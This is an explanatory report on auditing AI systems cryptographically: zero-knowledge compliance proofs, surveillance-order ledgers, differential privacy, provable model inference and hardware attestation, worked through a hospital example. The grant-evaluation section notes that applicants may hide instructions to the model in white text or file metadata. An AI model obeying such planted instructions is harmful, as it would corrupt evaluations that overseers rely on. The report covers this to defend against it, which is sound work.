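A cloud company that checks rules on encrypted columns could leave a violation out of its answer, and a hospital with the only key could misreport the result. A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor verify the result without trusting the company or the hospital. The hospital checks its own readable records and sends the auditor a short proof that the result is correct.

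### Turning a rule into a proof

The hospital starts with published commitments *x* and a hidden record *w* that matches them. It agrees with the auditor on a rule *R*, which is a program that outputs 1 if the record complies and 0 if it doesn't. It then proves that it knows a *w* that matches *x* and for which

*R*(*x*, *w*) = 1

The auditor learns only that this is true, and nobody can feasibly produce an acceptable proof of a false statement.

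Suppose the hospital's assistant gives each draft a risk score between 0 and 1, and a clinician must sign every draft that scores above 0.8. For each entry, the hospital works out two values. *High* is 1 if the score is above 0.8, and *unsigned* is 1 if there is no valid signature. Otherwise, each value is 0. An entry breaks the rule only if both are 1.

| Entry | Risk score | Signed? | *High* | *Unsigned* | Sum |
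|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.91 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.86 | No | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The hospital therefore has to prove that each sum is 0 or 1. It can use Pedersen commitments, which allow addition. To commit to a number *m*, it picks a random number *r* and computes *C* = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*, where *g* and *h* are public. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers:

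*C*₁ × *C*₂ = *g*^(*m*₁ + *m*₂) × *h*^(*r*₁ + *r*₂)

The auditor multiplies the commitments to *high* and *unsigned* to get a commitment to their sum. The hospital then uses a standard technique to prove that the hidden sum is 0 or 1 without revealing which. Entries A and B look the same to the auditor, and the hospital cannot produce a valid proof for entry C.

The hospital must also prove that it worked out both values correctly from the committed entry. Otherwise, it could enter 0 as the *high* value for C. The proof must therefore include comparing the score with 0.8 and checking the clinician's digital signature. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, explain that any computer program can be rewritten as one simple operation repeated many times on committed data, so in principle the hospital can prove compliance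 with any rule that a program can check. The auditor would learn that all 12,000 of Tuesday's entries comply, but not how many had high scores.

### Sealed surveillance orders

US judges can order technology companies to give investigators data about their users. Courts often seal these orders so that suspects don't find out, and many stay sealed because everyone forgets them. Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts. The public can't tell whether a judge approved each request.

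*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system in which each party posts commitments to a public append-only ledger. MIT News calls the system AUDIT in *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*.

| Party | What it posts | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order, and the date the seal expires | Nothing, because the design trusts judges to follow the procedure |
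| Law enforcement agency | A commitment to its request for data | The request is compatible with a judge's order |
| Company | A commitment to the data it handed over | It supplied only the data that the order and request cover |

When a seal expires, anyone can ask the court for the order and check it against the commitment. Until then, the proofs are meant to expose an agency that invents or alters an order. In 2016, for example, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures to wiretap a love interest.

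The agency's proof could show, for example, that the email address in its request is the one in the judge's order. To make this proof, the agency needs the random number used in the judge's commitment, and the judge can include that number in the sealed order. The public sees two commitments and a proof that they hide the same address.

Even this might reveal too much, because it links the request to a particular judge and date. The agency can instead prove that its request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without revealing which one. Judges could also sign on behalf of a whole circuit, a regional group of courts, so that criminals in a quiet district don't notice a new order from their local judge.

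### Joint statistics from separate courts

The public also wants to know how much surveillance takes place overall, but courts may not want to show each other their figures. Frankle and colleagues use multi-party computation to add up the figures. Each judge splits their figure into random shares and sends one share to each of the 12 circuit courts of appeals.

The example below uses three circuit courts and keeps only the last two digits of every sum. Judge A has issued 14 orders and judge B has issued 5.

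| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 | Circuit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A's shares | 62 | 71 | 81 | 14 |
| Judge B's shares | 30 | 48 | 27 | 5 |
| Circuit's total | 92 | 19 | 8 | 19 |

Each circuit adds its column and publishes the total. Together the totals show that the judges issued 19 orders, but an outsider can't work out either judge's number unless all the circuits collude. With only two judges, each could subtract their own number from 19 to find the other's, but with hundreds of judges the total reveals far less. The courts can also use more elaborate protocols to answer questions such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times.

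Twelve hospitals that rent the same model could use this method to find out how often clinicians discard its drafts, without any hospital revealing its own rate. Frankle and colleagues assume that courts enter true numbers, but a hospital might enter a false one to look better. Each hospital should therefore also prove that its number matches its committed entries.

### Measured costs

Frankle and colleagues tested their proofs on a computer with 16 processor cores, using messages of up to 1,232 bytes.

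| | Request matches a named order | Request matches one of 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Size of proof | 287 bytes | 287 bytes |
| Size of the key for checking proofs | 20.8 kilobytes | 10.2 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof | A few milliseconds | Up to 338 milliseconds |

Making a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes. This delay hardly matters for a surveillance order, which can take hours or days to process. But at five seconds per proof, the same computer would need almost 17 hours to make a separate proof for each of the hospital's 12,000 daily calls.

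Adding up figures from 300 judges took nearly eight minutes when every judge took part in the whole computation. With 12 circuit courts doing the work, totals for 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. Counting the judges whose figures were above a threshold was much slower. The circuit courts could handle nearly 250 judges in about the time that 35 judges needed on their own.

These times come from tests on random data, with every simulated court running on the same computer. They exclude the time judges would take to send their shares, and probably most of the delay on a real network.

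The prototype also proves less than the full design requires. Its three kinds of proof show that a party knows what a commitment hides, that two commitments hide the same content, or that a commitment matches one of many. None shows, for instance, that a file of emails stays within an order's date range. The software library can handle such rules in principle, but these measurements don't cover the computing resources they would need.

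The system also needs a trustworthy setup. Generating the keys for making and checking proofs requires random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court, generate the keys together. The keys are safe if at least one participant behaves honestly and destroys its random numbers.

### When both sides stay silent

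The ledger cannot expose an agency and a company that agree to exchange data and post nothing. If only one of them cheated, the other would notice and could tell the judge. Frankle and colleagues leave collusion to the courts, where a judge could check the ledger before accepting the data as evidence. That check would not help if investigators never brought the data to court.

Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues object in *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance* that ledgers like this do not force anyone to leave evidence before opening private data. In their design, a committee holds shares of a decryption key and uses them only after receiving proof of a valid warrant. Each request leaves a trace on the ledger. The hospital's key holders similarly check for a logged request before decrypting an entry. Fetzer and colleagues acknowledge that their system's ciphertexts are still too large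 for practical use.

### Secret rules

In intelligence work, both the records and the rules that govern them may be secret. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, propose a ledger on which an authority can prove that its records follow the rules while keeping both hidden.

Suppose an intelligence agency has a classified list of purposes for which analysts may use a model. It commits to the list in January. For each use in March, it proves that the purpose in the hidden record appears on the committed list. The public learns neither the purpose nor the list, but the agency can't quietly add a purpose in April to justify a use in March.

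The proof does not show that the rule is a good one, because a list that permitted everything would produce equally valid proofs. Someone outside the agency therefore has to read the list, and a court or a cleared inspector could sign the cryptographic commitment to it.

Goldwasser and Park also describe a variant in which an organisation pays a fee that depends on its hidden records, such as a fine for breaking a regulation. The scheme can run on Ethereum, and a simpler version with weaker guarantees can run on Bitcoin.

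Their design keeps records and rules secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Pedersen commitments have this property too, because for every value of *m* some *r* would give the same commitment. If someone breaks the mathematics in 30 years, the commitments published today will still reveal nothing. But that person could then open a commitment to a false value, so the hospital or agency would have to renew its old evidence before that happened. Frankle and colleagues recommend the same secrecy for national security, although their prototype used ordinary SHA-256 commitments.

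### Statistics that patients can check

Some audits do not need zero-knowledge proofs, because an official auditor may read the records and they are secret only from the public. The public would otherwise have to trust the figures the auditor publishes. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes VAMS, a system that lets people check these figures. It is designed for auditing access to medical records and British police requests for phone and internet records.

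Each request for someone's data is encrypted so that only that person and the auditors can read it, then added to an append-only log. The entry's identifier includes a counter that changes with every request and is encrypted under a key that the person can derive, so the identifiers look unrelated to outsiders. A patient can compute the identifiers for counters one, two, three and so on, and look each one up until there are no more entries.

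To publish statistics, the auditor turns each record into an odd number of partly false copies. With three copies, each field has its true value in two of them and the opposite value in the third. A record of an override on the day shift might produce these copies:

| | Override? | Night shift? |
|---|---|---|
| True record | Yes | No |
| Copy 1 | Yes | No |
| Copy 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Copy 3 | No | No |

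The auditor publishes the copies of all the records. No single copy is reliable, but the totals are. If *Y* of *N* records have a true "yes" in a field, the number of copies with a "yes" is

2*Y* + (*N* − *Y*) = *N* + *Y*

If 300 of 12,000 calls had overrides, 12,300 copies would have "yes" in the override field, and anyone could subtract 12,000 to get 300. Patients can also find their own copies and check that the auditor made them correctly, though this works only if enough patients check.

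The copies must be hard to match up, because anyone who matched them could find the true value of each field by taking the majority. VAMS labels each copy with a hash of the log entry's identifier and the copy's number. If outsiders can see those identifiers, they can compute the labels and match the copies, so a deployment should include a secret value in the hash.

Hicks and colleagues criticise the surveillance-order system for relying on a trusted setup and a particular court hierarchy. VAMS is simpler, but its auditors read everything, so overseers still learn too much.

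### Auditing a hidden model

Suppose several hospitals provide confidential records to train a model, and the model's bad advice later harms a patient. An auditor wants to know whether mislabelled training records contributed. But the hospitals will not reveal their records, and the model's supplier will not reveal the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, address this problem with a framework called Arc. It works in three stages:

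1. Training produces a receipt, a short cryptographic value that ties the model to its training data.
2. When someone uses the model, a longer receipt also covers the input and the answer.
3. In an audit, the parties put their data, the model and the answer into a multi-party computation. It checks these inputs against the receipt and then runs the auditor's test.

Without the receipts, a hospital could correct its mislabelled records just before the audit. Arc also identifies a party that sabotages the computation, so nobody can block an audit anonymously. The test could look for the training records that most influenced the answer, or check whether the advice would change if the patient's sex were different.

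Arc's method of checking inputs was up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives that Lycklama and colleagues tested, and its data was up to a million times smaller. These are best cases for one part of the process, and the audit test itself can still take a lot of computation. The test's result can also leak secrets. If it returned the most influential training record, the auditor would see a patient's file, so the parties have to choose tests carefully.

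In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) propose zero-knowledge audits for every stage of an AI system's life, from preparing data to monitoring the system in use. Their framework, ZKMLOps, manages setup, key exchange, proving and verification, and can work with different proof software. They tested it only for proving that a committed model produced a given output from an approved input.

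| Model | Parameters | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Credit or income classifiers | 110 to 7,800 | 0.4 to 0.7 seconds |
| MobileNet-v2, an image classifier | 0.4 million to 3.5 million | About 7.8 seconds |

Running the smallest model without a proof took 4.7 microseconds, so the proof multiplied the time by around 100,000. The image-classifier times are a poor guide to larger models because each size ran only once and the software padded all of them to the same amount of work. Proofs for language models, which have billions of parameters, need other methods.

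The proof also covers a slightly rounded version of the model, with errors of up to about 0.1%. An error of that size could turn a risk score of 0.8003 into 0.7996, and the draft would no longer need a signature. Scaramuzza and colleagues advise checking that the error is small enough for the relevant regulation. They also warn that a company could prove facts about the committed model while running a different one.

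### False inputs and rules that need judgement

A proof does not show whether the committed data are true. If the hospital falsely recorded every risk score as 0.79, it could prove perfect compliance without any signatures. Bamberger and colleagues write that a proof run on false data is "meaningless" for the legal question.

An independent record of the same event makes inputs harder to falsify. If the model's supplier also committed to each risk score, the hospital could prove that its scores matched the supplier's. The hospital could then falsify a score only with the supplier's help.

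Other rules are difficult to write as a program. Hicks and colleagues give two examples. Police may obtain communications records only if doing so is "necessary and proportionate", and staff may open a medical record only if doing so is in the patient's interests. These judgements may depend on facts that are not in the computer system. Judging whether advice was clinically reasonable raises a similar problem. A program could check that the assistant suggested follow-up within six weeks, but a six-week wait might be dangerous for some patients.

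The hospital can still prove that people followed a procedure, for example that a qualified clinician recorded a reason before acting and that a second clinician reviewed it within two days. Someone who can read the reason must judge whether it was a good one.

Having to write a rule precisely can be useful. Bamberger and colleagues describe a DNA analysis program that New York City's medical examiner used. The regulator approved it without defining which later changes would need new approval, so unidentified staff apparently decided. If the regulator had needed to specify the approved program for a proof, it would have had to decide this itself. A hospital would likewise have to decide whether a new prompt template counts as a new version of its assistant.

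But a precise rule is also hard to correct. If the threshold of 0.8 turns out to be too high, the proofs will still succeed while risky drafts go unsigned. An inspector who reads 50 notes to check signatures may also notice a wrong dose, which checking 50 proofs would not reveal. Bamberger and colleagues warn that revealing less means losing such chance discoveries, and that easily produced proofs might encourage organisations to hide information they could safely have disclosed.

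### Repeated questions

Several answers together can reveal a secret even if each comes with a perfect zero-knowledge proof. Suppose an auditor asks how many patients on a ward have HIV, and the answer is eight. The auditor then asks the same question about everyone except the patient in bed 12, and the answer is seven. The auditor now knows that the patient in bed 12 has HIV.

Yes-or-no questions can have the same effect. An auditor who could choose the threshold might ask whether every draft scoring above 0.5 has a signature, then try 0.75 or 0.25 depending on the answer. Ten questions would locate the highest score among the unsigned drafts to within 0.001. Frankle and colleagues similarly warn against publishing surveillance statistics too often, because criminals could compare changes in the totals with the timing of particular investigations.

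Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to published figures. The noise must be large enough that including or excluding any one person makes little difference to the probability of each possible answer:

Pr(answer with the person) ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr(answer without the person)

A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. For *ε* = 0.5, including a person's records can make any answer at most 1.65 times as likely. For a count of patients, the hospital can achieve this by adding random noise that shifts the answer up or down by two on average. The answers of eight and seven might then come out as six and nine, and the auditor could conclude almost nothing about bed 12. If the hospital counted entries instead, it would need more noise, because one patient may have many entries.

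An auditor could get around the noise by asking the same question 100 times and averaging the answers. This would reduce the typical error from two to about 0.2, which is enough to recover the exact count. The values of *ε* therefore add up over all the questions. Twenty questions at 0.5 each give a total of 10, and the limit on the ratio rises from 1.65 to about 22,000. The hospital has to set a maximum total in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when the auditor reaches it.

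Hicks and colleagues object that once the budget is used up, researchers could not use the data again, even if someone later invented a better analysis. This could also obstruct an investigation, because a hospital might let its budget run out on harmless questions before a regulator arrived. The rules should therefore reserve part of the budget for investigators.

A hospital could also use the noise to cheat, by choosing a convenient random number and attributing the result to chance. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that an organisation commit to its raw data and prove that it added noise by the agreed method. The hospital and the auditor should also generate the randomness together. The hospital commits to one random number, the auditor then sends another, and the sum determines the noise. The hospital therefore cannot control the noise, and the auditor cannot subtract it without knowing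 the hospital's number.

Differential privacy suits questions about large groups. Noise that shifts a count by two hardly affects a total of 300 overrides, but it could hide three deaths. A noisy answer also cannot prove strict compliance, such as that every risky draft was signed. For such proofs, the hospital and the auditor can agree in advance on a short list of rules with fixed thresholds and dates, so that the auditor cannot keep adjusting the question to single out one patient.

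## Proving which model produced a logged output

A log entry can be unaltered, signed and in its proper place but still name the wrong model, because the supplier's software can report the approved model's name even when a cheaper model produced the answer.

Smaller changes have the same effect. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists pruned weights, lower numerical precision and edits to the customer's prompt among the undisclosed changes that can subtly alter answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that an attacker could tamper with the model's text on its way to the user without an honest supplier knowing.

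A proof of inference shows that a model with particular weights produced a particular output from a particular prompt. An auditor can check the proof years later without seeing the weights or owning a GPU, the kind of processor that runs large models. Attestation by trusted hardware takes much less computation, but the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### From weights to a proof

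The process has four steps:

1. The supplier publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It rewrites the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers.
3. For each call, it proves that the committed weights, the prompt and the output satisfy all the equations.
4. The auditor checks the proof against the published commitment and the log entry.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying weights by activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer, and adding up the results. Many systems prove these sums with a method called sumcheck, which Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe in detail. Suppose the weights are 3 and 5, the activations are 2 and 4, and the supplier states that the sum is

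3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26

A straight line can represent each pair of numbers. The line *w*(*x*) = 3 + 2*x* gives the weights at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and *a*(*x*) = 2 + 2*x* gives the activations. The supplier multiplies the lines and sends the auditor the result:

*h*(*x*) = 6 + 10*x* + 4*x*²

The auditor checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 6 + 20 = 26, then picks a random number, say 10, and computes *h*(10) = 506. The supplier opens its commitments at the same point, which gives *w*(10) = 23 and *a*(10) = 22. Since 23 × 22 = 506, the auditor accepts the sum.

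A supplier that falsely claimed the sum was 27 would have to send a different curve. Two different curves of this kind meet in at most two points, so checking at a random number from a large enough range would almost certainly expose the false claim. Real systems work with remainders after division by a prime and choose the random number from a very large range, about 2¹²⁴ values in one recent system. Each round of questions halves the list of numbers, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds.

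Some steps in a model, such as exponentials, don't reduce to sums and products. For these, the supplier proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. The supplier also replaces the auditor's random numbers with hashes of everything it has sent so far, and it can't steer these hashes towards a false result. It can then produce the proof without exchanging messages with the auditor, and the hospital can store the proof next to the log entry.

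The auditor doesn't always need to read the prompt. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a system for medical decisions and audit logs in which the auditor may see only a commitment to the prompt. The supplier still sees the prompt, as in any ordinary call. Wang's secrecy proof assumes that the prompt is hard to guess, which is reasonable for a long visit note but less so for a standard request that contains only a patient number.

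### The fall in cost

Sanjaya and colleagues tested an earlier system, zkGPT, on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Proving 64 tokens (words or parts of words) took 147.7 seconds on a machine with 192 processor cores. Running the model took 94.55 milliseconds, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long.

zkComposer speeds this up by dividing the model into parts and proving them at the same time. Neighbouring parts share one commitment to the activations that pass between them, so the supplier can't change the values at the join. This made proving GPT-2 up to 6.84 times faster. NanoZK similarly proves each layer separately, and its proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes. However, Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers, while GPT-2's layers have 768. The estimate of about 14 minutes for GPT-2 is therefore a projection.

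Larger models need a measure that accounts for their size, such as proving time per parameter and token. In 2024, zkLLM, a system by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, generated a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, or about 30 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a system that is 40 to 64 times faster by this measure. FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, is about as fast as the system in *Sable* and also hides the model's weights.

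| System | Largest model tested | GPU | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | A100 | About 30 | Small | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.48 to 0.75 | 111 to 500 megabytes | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | H100 | 0.56 per parameter used | 18.8 megabytes | Yes |

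These GPUs belong to three different generations, so part of the improvement since 2024 comes from faster chips. The models also differ, since FlashProve's is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. When Solberg tested Sable on a smaller model of this type, Sable took 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve per parameter used.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives FlashProve's speed as 17 tokens a second for one request and 111 for a batch of 24. At the lower speed, a 1,024-token request takes about a minute. An earlier open system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours and a 93.6-gigabyte proof for about 1,000 tokens on FlashProve's test model, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. VerInf ran on a small desktop machine, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

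Proving an output still takes far more compute than running the model. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own inference. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving.

### How much of the answer each proof covers

Sable's proof covers both the whole reply, including where the model stopped, and the sampling, which is the random choice of each word. The random numbers depend on a value the customer provides, so the supplier can't generate several answers and keep the one it prefers.

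FlashProve's standard check covers much less. According to Solberg, it proves the model's calculation on up to 1,024 tokens but compares only the next token with the model's first choice. An optional check covers every token of a stored reply but uses a looser criterion. Neither check verifies the sampling or detects that someone has cut a reply short. In a hospital, the missing text could include a warning to repeat a blood test. The limit of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, may also be too small for a visit note, two laboratory reports and the assistant's instructions.

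Sable's weakness is that each proof reveals some information about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and at 12,000 calls a day, the hospital's auditor would have that many on the second day. A proof that covers several calls also exposes their prompts to everyone who checks it. Sable therefore suits open models and auditors who may read the records, and these conditions rule out most uses on a classified network.

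FlashProve hides the model's weights, and its designers proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. A slow reference verifier written in Lean gave the same result as the fast verifier used in practice on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic warned the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code may not match exactly. Nobody has formally verified the software that makes the proofs. An error in it shouldn't cause the auditor to accept a false proof, because the auditor checks proofs with separate software, but it could leak the weights.

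Proofs that have to last need cryptography that will stay secure. NanoZK relies on an elliptic curve of about 256 bits, a size whose security is now in doubt, and someone who broke the curve could forge proofs. Sable and FlashProve instead rely on hash functions, which are expected to withstand quantum computers.

### What proofs would cost the hospital

Suppose the hospital's model has 32 billion parameters and each call involves 1,000 tokens, counting both prompt and answer. At Sable's speeds, the proving time per call would be between

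32 billion × 1,000 × 0.48 picoseconds ≈ 15 seconds

and

32 billion × 1,000 × 0.75 picoseconds = 24 seconds

The 12,000 daily calls would therefore keep about two to three RTX PRO 6000 GPUs busy around the clock. Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for proving 4,096 tokens implies a GPU cost of roughly $130 to $200 a day, or $47,000 to $73,000 a year. The lower figures assume the supplier proves several calls together. Proving short calls separately could cost more, because the GPU is idle part of the time.

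With FlashProve and a model like the one in its test, the same workload would need about 1.3 H100s. The supplier would first need 39 minutes to commit to the weights. That commitment covers about 16 million requests, or more than three and a half years of the hospital's calls.

Storing the proofs may be harder than making them. At 18.8 megabytes each, FlashProve's proofs for one day would take up about 225 gigabytes, nearly a thousand times as much as the hospital's encrypted records. Checking one proof takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so checking them all would occupy about three threads continuously. The hospital could delete each proof after the auditor has checked it and keep only a signed result, but later readers would have to trust that auditor.

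A cheaper arrangement is to prove only a random sample. The supplier can make a proof after it has answered, so the auditor can wait until witnesses have signed the day's log head and then choose 120 of the 12,000 calls. If the supplier had used another model for 5% of calls, the chance that the sample missed all of them would be

0.95¹²⁰ ≈ 0.2%

This would reduce the proving time to between 30 and 48 minutes a day. A sample would probably miss a single substituted call, but an investigator could still demand a proof for the call in dispute. For that proof, the supplier would have to keep the old weights, and the hospital would have to keep the prompt, output and settings. Since the hospital rents the model, its contract should require all this before anything goes wrong.

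### Why honest reruns disagree

An auditor with access to the weights might prefer to rerun the model and compare its output with the logged one. On ordinary GPU software, rounding differences can make an honest supplier fail this test.

Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long addition depends on the order of the numbers. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is rounded away and the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

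A GPU may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once or uses different software, and this can change how the results are rounded. The difference is usually too small to matter. But if two words have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then differ. A mismatch between the logged output and a rerun therefore doesn't prove fraud, and a dishonest supplier that used a different model can blame rounding.

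Sable avoids the problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding decision. The same prompt, settings and random seed then always give the same output. The replacement loses some accuracy. On a collection of Wikipedia text, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored up to 1.6 percentage points lower than the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and up to 1.7 points lower on school mathematics problems. FlashProve also uses whole numbers, and its choice of next token differed from the original model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another.

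A hospital would therefore need to evaluate and approve the whole-number version itself. The supplier would also have to use that version to answer clinicians, because a proof about it would not cover text that the original model generated. Solberg's software generated text about as fast as a common compressed version for single requests, and at 79% of that version's speed for batches of 32.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a method that aims to prove the output of ordinary GPU software without changing how the supplier runs it. The checks allow for small rounding differences, and tests on five models produced no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. Proving the output of a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and the argument that the proof keeps secret data hidden is still incomplete.

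### Opening a random part of the computation

Some checks cost much less because they inspect only part of the calculation or accept a statistical match. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the supplier commit to every activation in a Merkle tree. The auditor then picks a random value in the output layer, and the supplier opens it along with all the values that feed into it. The auditor uses the committed weights to check that

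*aⱼ* = φ(Σ *wᵢⱼaᵢ*)

Here *aⱼ* is the chosen value, the *aᵢ* are the values that feed into it, the *wᵢⱼ* are the weights between them, and φ is a fixed function. The auditor picks one of the *aᵢ* at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the prompt. Anchuri and colleagues found that false calculations typically differ from the true ones only in the late layers, so following a path works better than checking isolated values. A path also has to end at the real prompt, which the supplier can't change.

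Making such a proof takes milliseconds. Anchuri and colleagues describe the proofs as moderately larger than those of full cryptographic systems. In the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, one check opens at least 4,096 activations and 4,096 weights, or 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. A path through all 32 layers would therefore take at least half a megabyte.

The test gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof. The guarantee applies when the supplier uses a model that behaves very differently from the approved one, and in experiments the test never missed such a model. It may not catch a compressed copy of the approved model, which behaves much like the original. The test also reveals weights and activations to the auditor.

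*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) looks for smaller changes. The supplier stores a fingerprint of the model's activations, and an auditor with the weights runs the same text through the model and compares fingerprints. The comparison tolerates differences between GPUs, and in the published tests it detected every change in numerical precision with no false alarms. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 output tokens, so even if all 1,000 tokens of each call were output, the hospital would store about 99 megabytes a day. The results are statistical, and a supplier of a closed model is unlikely to give the auditor its weights.

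If two companies run the same open model and at least one is honest, an auditor can settle a disagreement between them without rerunning the whole calculation. Anchuri and colleagues describe a procedure that repeatedly halves the disputed calculation until it isolates one step, which the auditor then checks. A calculation with a billion steps would take about 30 halvings. Both companies need software that rounds numbers identically, or they could get different results and end up in a dispute even if both are honest.

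Another approach builds on methods that hide the customer's prompt from the supplier. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes two ways to extend these methods to check which model was used, with little added overhead. This could suit a hospital that already uses private inference. The paper's claim that cryptographic proofs are infeasible for large models dates from February 2026, before Sable and FlashProve.

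### Correct execution and correct advice

A commitment identifies a set of weights but doesn't show that the model performs well. For an open model, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published files and confirm that it belongs to the model the hospital evaluated. For a closed model, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose in *zkLLMPoT* that the supplier commit to the weights before an auditor chooses the test questions. The supplier then proves the model's score on those questions, and can't tune the model to the test because it has already fixed the weights.

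For a 13-billion-parameter model, generating the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. These times are sums of measurements for the main operations, so a complete proof could take longer. If the test and each later proof of inference used the same commitment, the auditor would know that the tested model wrote the hospital's drafts.

A model that answers 95% of test cases correctly could still be wrong on 600 of the hospital's 12,000 daily calls, and the proofs for those calls would be as valid as the others. A proof would also be valid if the software had retrieved another patient's laboratory report, because the model would have processed that report correctly.

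A clinician still has to judge whether an answer was safe, and whether it was lawful can depend on why someone asked for it. On the intelligence network, a proof could establish which supplier's model wrote last winter's summary, but it would not show whether the analyst had requested the summary for a prohibited purpose.

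## Logging inside trusted hardware

Trusted hardware needs far less computation than a cryptographic proof to tie an answer to a model. It can also run the log and control what leaves the machine. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the software on the chip, and everyone who can physically reach the machine.

### Attestation step by step

Suppose the hospital's supplier runs its model in a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system whose memory the processor encrypts to keep the machine's owner out. Before the hospital sends a prompt, the two sides go through six steps:

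1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software and settings it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The hospital sends a fresh random number, and the protected software generates a key pair.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the new public key.
4. The hospital checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the processor's signing key up to the manufacturer. The chain shows that a genuine processor signed the report, and the random number shows that the report is new.
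5. The hospital compares the measurement with the approved value, which reviewers publish after reading the source code and compiling it themselves.
6. The hospital opens an encrypted channel using the public key in the report. Only the software it has just checked has the private key.

Mistakes in handling keys can defeat these protections. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a flaw in Venice, a service that resells access to protected models. The key for encrypting each answer was sent outside the encrypted part of the request, so Venice's server could have substituted its own key and read the answer. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw.

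The protected software can also put a signing key in the report and sign every log entry with it. An auditor can then link each entry to the approved software. The hospital has to store the report and its certificates with the log, because the machine may be gone by the time anyone investigates.

The model runs on a GPU, which needs its own check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on current hardware. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, encrypts its connections to the processor and to other GPUs, and signs a report. It releases the keys for those connections only after the chain of reports passes verification.

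*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a system in which software inside the virtual machine checks the GPU's report, so the hospital does not have to check it directly. The software starts the model only if the check passes. It also compares the model's weights with hashes fixed in the approved version. A correct measurement therefore also identifies the model, without a proof of inference.

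### A signed record of each evaluation

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* specifies the record an agency should keep of each attested answer. For each application, this is a signed bundle containing the time, the model's output, a measurement of the model and scoring rules, and separate hashes of the original file and the text given to the model.

The two texts differ because applicants may hide instructions to the model in white text or in a file's metadata. Software removes these instructions before the application reaches the model and lists anything suspicious in a report. A hospital could process outside referral letters the same way.

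This cleaning takes place outside the protected machine, so attestation does not cover it. An agency could remove an awkward paragraph along with the hidden text. To rule this out, an auditor has to repeat the cleaning on the original file, hash the result, and compare it with the second hash.

### Declaring data before it leaves

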